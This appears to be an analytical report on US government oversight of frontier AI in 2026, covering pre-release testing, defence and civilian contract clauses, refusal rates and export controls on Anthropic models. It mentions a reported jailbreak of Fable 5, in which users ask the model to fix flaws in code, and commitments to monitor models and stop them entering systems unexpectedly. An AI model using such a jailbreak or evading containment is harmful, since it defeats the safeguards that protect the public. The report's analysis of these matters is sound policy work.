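A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the Trump administration's AI framework was final, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House arranged to brief companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, although the first three had commented on a draft.

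Two press reports suggest that testing is the main purpose. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that relays the American outlet Axios, describes the 30 days as time for safety assessments. But an agreement intended for testing does not necessarily forbid other uses.

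The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Secrecy about the test itself can't fully explain this, since an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

The public record doesn't settle how the government may use a preview copy of a model or what happens to the copy when the preview period ends. The agreement each developer signs on joining the scheme should state both explicitly. Semafor notes that companies that missed the August briefing may have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms.

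### What a head start is worth

One way to value early access is to estimate how much models improve during the head start. Researchers often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/122) over a head start of *d* days.

A lead of 14, 30 or 90 days would multiply the length of the tasks a model can complete by about 1.08, 1.19 or 1.67, respectively. If the best public model could complete a ten-hour task, a government with a 30-day lead would have a model that could complete a task of about 12 hours. With a 90-day lead, the task could be nearly 17 hours long.

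The result depends on the assumed rate of progress, so the table also shows a faster and a slower rate. The 44-day row adds two weeks of restricted preview to the government's 30 days.

| Head start | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 30 days | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 44 days | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 90 days | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.34 |

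These figures are averages, which can mislead because models improve in jumps, when a developer releases a new one. Imagine a single developer that releases a model every 122 days, each able to do tasks twice as long as the last. For 30 days of each cycle, a government with 30 days' early access has a model that can do tasks twice as long as the public's model can. For the other 92 days, it has the same model as everyone else. The government's average advantage over the cycle (the geometric mean) is a factor of 1.19, but its advantage on any given day is a factor of either 2 or 1.

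Some releases are much bigger advances than others. If a new model can do tasks four times as long, the government has a fourfold advantage during the 30 days of early access, which is as much as eight months of average progress. The jump may matter even more if it gives the model an ability that no earlier model had. For example, if the new model were the first that could find a certain kind of flaw in the software that runs power stations, then for a month few people outside the developer and the government would have that ability.

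An agency can still use what it learns in that month after the preview ends. A flaw remains usable until someone else finds it and the manufacturer repairs it, which may take years. A rule on reporting flaws might therefore limit the government's advantage more than a shorter preview would.

The calculation may also overstate the advantage. An agency may spend half of a 30-day preview connecting the model to its systems and training its staff. Task length measures ability at certain kinds of work, mostly with computers, and a model that can do tasks 19% longer doesn't make an army or a police force 19% more powerful. The preview also gives the government no lead over the developer, whose staff will have had the model first.

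The government's early access would also depend on the number of developers. If five companies each released a covered model every four months and gave the government access 30 days before release, the previews would total 150 days in every four-month period of about 122 days. If release dates were spread out, agencies would almost always have at least one unreleased model. That model would give them an advantage only when it was better than the best one on the market, which could happen often in a close race between developers.

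### Who does the testing now

CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, has had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and pushed him out four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up shares in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, is now also its acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

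The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Department of War requested $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure, 4,600 times the centre's annual budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which suggests that at least one developer would prefer a stronger tester.

Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as De Mooy writes, and by August members of Congress were asking for an explanation. The timing isn't entirely clear, because National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* credits CAISI with a July assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The halt may have applied only to American models at first, or it may have come later than reported.

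The former White House staffer writes in *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared, and could not communicate with other agencies. If so, the government's main civilian testers were idle during the events that led it to want more testing.

Besides having limited money and staff, testers have no standard way to check whether AI agents work safely. Many new models work as agents, which carry out a long series of steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way. Inspecting every step takes more time, and a 30-day limit leaves little time for it.

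The centre's new reporting line to the White House may bring it political interference, more money or both. Either way, the informality of the reporting line is a problem, because an official who receives an instruction by telephone may have no record of it to show an inspector or a congressional committee. The centre also had no permanent basis in statute as of May, which left its staff less protected if they reported something unwelcome.

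President Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments present model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

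One argument for letting security agencies lead the testing is that the NSA presumably knows far more about breaking into computers than a centre with $10 million a year could learn. But an agency that spies on foreign computers has more use for an unreleased model than a standards institute does, so a written limit on other uses is more important if that agency does the testing.

### The September accord and its milestones

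On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business. The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

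In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary pledges that many of the same firms made to President Biden in 2023. He finds that it goes further in one respect, by including a commitment to place outside experts inside the development process, where they could warn of dangers.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should have its internal team and an external auditor in place, and should announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House statement that CNA reports.

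None of the accord's reported commitments gives the government access to a model. The outside experts and auditors would see a great deal, but they would not be government testers, and the auditors would report to the company's board. The administration hasn't explained how it will check that companies keep their commitments. To examine an unreleased model, officials must still rely on a testing agreement or the June order's framework. The accord and the testing agreements don't cover all the same companies. Microsoft agreed in May to let the government test its models but didn't sign the accord. Nvidia signed it but wasn't among the five developers with testing agreements in May.

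## Terms of use in defence and intelligence contracts

A government agency's contract for an AI model determines what the agency may do with the model. The clause on permitted uses gets most of the attention, but clauses on hosting, updates and records can matter just as much, because they determine who would notice a forbidden use and who could stop it.

Only fragments of the American defence contracts are public. OpenAI has published extracts from one agreement, and a lawsuit has produced several hundred pages on four developers. The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard AI clause for the purchases it arranges, which are mostly for civilian agencies.

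### What the lawsuit disclosed

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that the news outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the Pentagon's July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments.

All four agreements provide for an exchange of information as well as software. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on where their technology is heading, and join simulated crises known as tabletop exercises. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

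The companies must also forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. A developer knows more than anyone else about its next model, so its forecasts are useful, but the Pentagon shouldn't rely on them alone.

Later amendments added products and services that the government redacted. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts in September, and those may contain one. The disclosed papers therefore reveal much more about how Google and xAI cooperate with the Pentagon than about any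 limits the companies placed on classified use.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for classified work. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) adds Oracle, making eight. Warren, a Democratic senator, complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

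Several of the eight are best known for selling chips or cloud computing, so an agency may get a developer's model through a cloud company. The developer's restrictions then generally bind the agency only if its contract with the cloud company repeats them.

The Pentagon's published usage figures are for GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. More than 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million staff have used the portal, according to a Pentagon press release relayed by RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*. That is about 57%, but it counts anyone who tried the portal once and doesn't cover use in classified operations.

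Google's Gemini was the only model on the portal until the department added ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok around the end of August. ChatGPT Mil is for routine work such as analysing documents. The department presents Grok as a tool for missions as well as for logistics and procurement.

A model adapted for government is not necessarily better than the public version. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. This is only one person's estimate, but it illustrates that a government gains little from a capable model if its systems don't let staff use it fully.

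### Permitted uses

A contract can list the uses it permits, permit everything except certain named uses, or permit everything lawful. A list of permitted uses gives the developer the most control, because the agency must ask before using the model for anything else. With named exceptions, the developer must foresee the uses it would object to. An all-lawful-uses clause lets the government use the model in any lawful way, even if the developer's own usage policy prohibits it.

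The Pentagon favoured the broadest option. Its AI strategy memo of January 2026 called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by longform.social, a commentary site. Anthropic insisted that the contract limit fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and talks broke down.

OpenAI then reached an agreement that combined the broad permission with some limits. In the extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published on 28 February, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. The original limits were as follows:

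- The department may not use the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- The system may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities.
- Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), surveillance statutes and department directives. It may not include "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".
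- Domestic law enforcement is off limits except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

Most of these limits forbid only what law or policy already forbids. They still have some value because they make unlawful use a breach of contract too, which could give OpenAI grounds to end the service. But they offer little protection against harmful uses that Congress hasn't prohibited.

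The clause on weapons is also narrower than OpenAI's public position. The company lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The published clause bans such use only where a separate rule requires human control, and the department itself sets some of those rules.

OpenAI says this doesn't matter, because the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today" and later changes wouldn't loosen it. The extracts only partly support this. They date one document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and name the others without dates. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) emphasises the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which don't mention a date either. A court could easily read "applicable law" as the law in force when the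 department uses the model.

Unpublished parts of the agreement may settle the point. Drafters who want to freeze the rules should write "as in force on" and a date after each law or policy, and attach copies of any policy that the agency can change on its own.

### Buying personal data

The words "all lawful purposes" matter a lot for surveillance because the government can lawfully obtain a great deal of personal data. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations, purchases and browsing habits, and government agencies can buy this information from data brokers.

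American surveillance law mainly restricts how the government intercepts communications and compels companies to hand over records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The case didn't concern records that an agency buys, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also does little to restrict such purchases, because it mostly covers wiretaps and other collection with surveillance devices. Internal rules limit what agencies may do with bought data, but the executive branch can change them.

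Until recently, the work involved also limited this kind of surveillance. Suppose an agency buys the location histories of 10 million phones, and an analyst can study 50 of them a day. A hundred analysts would need about eight years to study them all. A model that did the work in a week would remove that limit without any change in the law.

It is doubtful that OpenAI's original wording prevented this. The department could have argued that information on sale to anyone isn't "private", or that monitoring subject to some internal rules isn't "unconstrained". After criticism, OpenAI published new language on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal information.

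This wording is an improvement because it covers a practice that the law may allow. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit its reach. If an agency buys worldwide location data to look for foreign agents, and the data includes millions of Americans, it can say that it isn't deliberately tracking them. A stronger clause would also restrict searches for Americans within data collected for another purpose.

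OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. The new clauses that OpenAI published don't include this promise. The promise also applies only to services under this contract, so it doesn't cover the preview copies that the NSA can receive under the June executive order.

The terms that OpenAI and the Pentagon finally signed are hard to confirm. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that they had not yet formally signed the revision. The amendment The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, before the new language existed. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's red lines, including the one against mass domestic surveillance.

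### Usage policies and refusals

A developer's usage policy restricts what customers may do with its models. Contract drafters have to decide whether the policy applies to the government and, if so, whether later changes to it also apply. If later changes apply, the developer can narrow the permitted uses at any time. If the contract incorporates the policy as it stood at signing, both sides know the limits in advance.

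The GSA first proposed an AI clause that would have prevailed over any conflicting vendor policy. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would also have given the government a licence "for any lawful Government purpose".

But a contract that overrides a vendor's policy doesn't remove the refusals that come from a model's training or from the filters around it. The GSA therefore added in its draft that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". It also wrote that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off some filters but could have kept refusals that came from training. The draft gave no method for distinguishing refusals caused by filters from those caused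 by training.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated contract labelled P00003, one of the released documents. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

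OpenAI denies ever agreeing to such language. Its spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the outlet to disregard the confirmation while the department investigated.

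OpenAI's own account supports the conclusion that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI agreed or which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Some refusals should be removed because they block legitimate work. If military staff made 100,000 legitimate requests a day and filters wrongly blocked one in every thousand, 100 requests would fail each day, some of them perhaps urgent. A contract can reduce these errors without weakening the important limits by setting a maximum rate of mistaken refusals on an agreed set of lawful tasks and separately listing the requests that the model must still refuse.

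### How a ban differs from a technical restriction

A contractual ban leaves the model capable of the prohibited use. The ban works only if someone discovers the misuse, proves it and is willing to act against a powerful customer. A technical restriction works immediately and doesn't require anyone to confront the customer.

Technical restrictions often lack the context needed to identify unlawful surveillance. A filter can detect some dangerous topics from the words alone, but the legality of surveillance often depends on who the people are and why the agency wants the information. Suppose an analyst gives a model a table of phone locations and asks which phones regularly travel together. The request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. The analyst can also divide the job into small requests that each look harmless.

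OpenAI says it uses both methods. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other protections around the model), which it says lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It says other developers, by contrast, have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, but it doesn't name them or offer evidence. OpenAI's filters probably add protection, but verifying that a surveillance programme is lawful would require facts about its targets that OpenAI might never see.

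### Hosting and updates

A developer that hosts a model itself can change the filters, watch for misuse and cut off the service. If the model runs on the agency's own disconnected machines, the service is more reliable for the agency, but the developer depends almost entirely on the contract to control how the agency uses the model. A developer that agrees to such hosting should at least require the agency to report how many copies exist, where they run and when it deletes them.

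OpenAI chose to host its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but less so for a system that picks targets at a headquarters and sends them to weapons over a network.

Drafters must also decide whether the agency gets a fixed version of the model or automatic updates. A fixed version behaves predictably, and the agency can test it thoroughly, but it soon falls behind. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a year-old version can complete tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can. Automatic updates keep the agency current but let the developer change what the model refuses to do, perhaps without the agency knowing.

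Under the GSA's March draft, vendors would have to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use a major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. They would also have to report within seven days any change they identified that materially weakened safety guardrails. Similar terms would help in defence contracts. OpenAI's published wording requires rigorous testing before AI goes into autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, but unless the contract states which updates require a new test, an agency could test one model and deploy another.

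### Logs and cleared staff

Logs record what users asked a model and how it answered. Without them, nobody can reliably investigate a suspected breach. The contract should therefore state who keeps the logs and for how long, and who may read them.

Confidentiality makes it difficult for developers to check whether agencies follow their terms of use. The GSA's March draft required vendors to keep their "eyes off" government data, so staff could read it only when necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. This is sensible protection for tax records or military plans, but it also stops a developer from looking through conversations for violations. Even a developer with strong views on military use may know little about how its model is used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether a deadly American airstrike in Iran had involved the company's tools,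 he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

One alternative is to give the logs to an inspector who works for neither the developer nor the unit using the model. The agency could keep its secrets while the inspector checked whether the model was used only as permitted, but an inspector who reported only to the agency's head would provide little oversight of that person.

Developers can also send staff with security clearance. Under the February amendment, OpenAI engineers may work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help personnel install and use the system. OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop", which could mean that they approve sensitive uses in advance or only that they advise on technical problems.

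Embedded staff may learn about a misuse that no filter would catch. But the government decides who has clearance and can withdraw it, and secrecy rules may stop employees from telling their own managers what they saw. Their job is also to make the product useful to the people around them. If drafters want embedded staff to serve as a check, the contract must specify what they can see, whom they can tell and whether they can halt a use.

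### Data and customised models

Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon gave developers information partly to guide how they developed their technology. Under the GSA's more protective March draft, the government would own everything its staff entered, everything the model produced and any custom work, and vendors could not use government data to train models for anyone else.

Such a rule prevents a developer from turning government secrets into an advantage over its competitors. It also makes the contract less valuable to the developer, which might ask for a higher price or other favours in return.

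An agency that owns its modifications to a model still depends on the vendor. Under the draft, the government would own the modifications, but the vendor would keep the base model, and the modifications are useless without it. The GSA required vendors to let agencies export their data in open formats, which would help an agency change suppliers. But an agency needs a licence for the base model to keep using its customised version after the contract ends, and the draft licence lasted only as long as the contract.

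### The civilian clause after two revisions

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the GSA pulled back from the March draft's "any lawful Government purpose" licence in its June draft. The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

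Despite that title, the clause is formally a "class deviation", an exception to the agency's existing rules that serves as policy until the GSA withdraws or replaces it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that officials may also add the clause to existing contracts.

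| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All AI purchases through the GSA | Those where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise their use of US systems |
| Political bias | The model must be neutral and nonpartisan | Contractors must make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
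| Logs | Count as government data | Excluded from the definition of the model's outputs |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system | "Reasonable" costs, with no stated cap | At most 25% of the order |

The final clause also requires an audit trail with a summary of the steps a system records when working as an agent. The trail helps an agency supervise the model, but the agency's own inspectors or a court would still have to supervise the agency.

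### Termination and the supplier's veto

Contracts can let the developer stop the service immediately, require it to give notice, or forbid it from withdrawing early. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms. The GSA's March draft would have made the licence irrevocable for the duration of the contract, while letting the government suspend its own use.

The Pentagon has serious reasons for not wanting a supplier to be able to stop an operation. A commander who loses a model mid-mission may have no time to replace it, and people could die. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that military leaders credit Project Maven, an AI programme that analyses drone and satellite images, with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, but adds that many claims about the technology remain untested. Suddenly losing a system that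 troops rely on is dangerous even if its benefits are smaller than advertised.

Officials also can't predict what a company will object to next. New managers may have different views, and so may employees. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites Google's work on Project Maven as an example of tension between a company's staff and management over defence work.

Finally, changing suppliers takes time. On 10 September, more than six months after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, its official Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Vincent reports. He said the work on Maven had moved much sooner. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any developer might fall behind.

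An agency that uses several suppliers is less vulnerable to a veto by any one of them. If one company refuses a request, the agency can take it to another, which weakens developers as a check on the government. The May agreements probably helped the Pentagon in both respects.

The danger of a sudden shutdown is a strong argument against letting a developer withdraw without warning, but a much weaker one against limits both sides agreed to in advance. A commander who knows that a model must not be used to monitor Americans can plan for that limit. The Pentagon could reply that someone must still decide whether a particular operation breaks the limit, and that if the developer makes that decision, it has a veto.

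A contract could keep its limits on use, send disputes to an independent, security-cleared arbitrator and require the developer to continue the service for, say, 90 days while a dispute is being decided. That would protect an operation already under way. But if the dispute were about domestic surveillance, the surveillance could also continue for 90 days, so drafters might want to let the arbitrator suspend a particular use at once while the rest of the service continues.

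## Government control over who else may use a model

A defence contract governs what one agency may do with a model. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration also began to influence which other organisations could use the newest models. It sent Anthropic a binding export-control letter and made a request to OpenAI. Companies have since sought to join a "trusted partner" programme whose rules the government has not published.

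### Restricted releases before the government stepped in

Developers had held back models before officials asked them to. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it worried about disinformation, as Hurel recalls in the RUSI commentary. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

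The companies chose the members themselves and often included major business customers, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a large bank to a rural water company or to the volunteers who maintain free software.

A developer can withhold only its own model, so a bank that Anthropic left out of Glasswing could still ask OpenAI. If a government approves every developer's list of users, a bank that officials reject cannot get access from another developer.

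### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to a limited group, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. No foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model without a licence. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

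*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American citizens in the United States therefore lost access to Fable 5, although they were formally still allowed to use it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon warned that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to take the warning seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. It says officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to read certain code and fix its flaws. It adds that the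 demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Independent testers might have settled the dispute, but they lost access to the models along with everyone else.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a particular company to get a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

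The lawyers find the use of these powers novel in several respects:

- **The model as technology.** The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Lutnick didn't identify what else Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for.
- **Remote use as an export.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving its code or technology, has not received an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it.
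- **Worldwide reach.** The regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, under a doctrine called "deemed exports". Former White House official Chris McGuire said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from that doctrine because of its effect on American business.

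Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so such a case is harder to bring than one against most regulators. The order was later withdrawn, which may also leave the court with nothing to decide.

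### From a ban on foreigners to a list of Americans

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained suspended.

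The annex turned the order from a rule about foreigners into a way of choosing among domestic customers. An American company with only American staff had never needed a licence, but in practice it couldn't get Mythos 5 unless it was on the list.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after it had switched the models off. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern, so other developers learned little about what would satisfy the government.

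### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and, "at their request", was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

OpenAI cited no law requiring the restriction. It called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026). On 9 July, 13 days later, it began the general release of Sol after the administration approved it, Quartz (2026) reports.

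OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" does not make clear whether the company informed officials of its choice of partners or waited for their consent. Semafor described the partners as government-approved and Quartz called them government-vetted. If officials received the names in advance and OpenAI expected to drop anyone they objected to, informing them would have nearly the same effect as seeking their consent.

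The request also covered Terra, a less powerful version. According to OpenAI, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price. If officials were worried only about new capabilities, it isn't obvious why Terra's release had to wait. One possible reason is that a model's general performance is a poor guide to its ability to break into computers.

### Gold Eagle and the disputed approvals

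On 14 July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the president had ordered in June. The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), AI companies, or others using their models, are expected to test software for flaws, the software's makers to write fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure to install them.

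The White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect reported flaws and rank them by urgency. It also wanted to stop agencies from scanning the same software twice. The announcement did not address who may use a model.

Three days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. One person said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access. CNBC also cited one person as saying that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

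The evidence for a standing approval system is thin. The claim about Gold Eagle comes from a CNBC report that relies on a single unnamed person. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* states the claim more firmly but relies on the same report.

But the official's denial doesn't fit what happened in June, when Lutnick signed a letter with a list of approved organisations attached. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as later writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official could reply that those approvals came under export law, while the denial concerned the voluntary scheme. The government clearly approved the users of Mythos 5 for a few days in June, but it remains unproven whether it has routinely approved partner lists since July.

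### Criteria, appeals and the position in December

Membership of the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The June executive order, Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5 and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 all use the phrase "trusted partner", but the government hasn't explained whether all three refer to the same organisations.

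Three clues suggest how officials choose who may use a model. Lutnick wrote that he had considered "diversion risks" (the chance that a model would reach the wrong users) and had found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". According to Semafor, the government also objected that some earlier Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. A company could guess from this that it needs a defensive role, good security and no troubling foreign ties, but it couldn't tell what standard it must meet on each.

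The government was no more open about the members. When it cleared the first users of Mythos 5, Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies they were. Mayer Brown lists other unanswered questions about Gold Eagle, including which infrastructure operators will see the findings and whether a software company may warn its own customers about a flaw.

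The government also has not published a way to appeal. Hurel asks what recourse exists for "those placed on the wrong side of the line". A company that officials never answer is in an even weaker position than one they refuse, because it has no decision to challenge.

The testing framework might answer some of these questions, but the White House had still not published it in mid-October. CNA's report on the 3 December meeting about the September accord doesn't mention trusted partners. No membership list, selection criteria or appeal procedure had become public by early December.

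### What officials could do with the list

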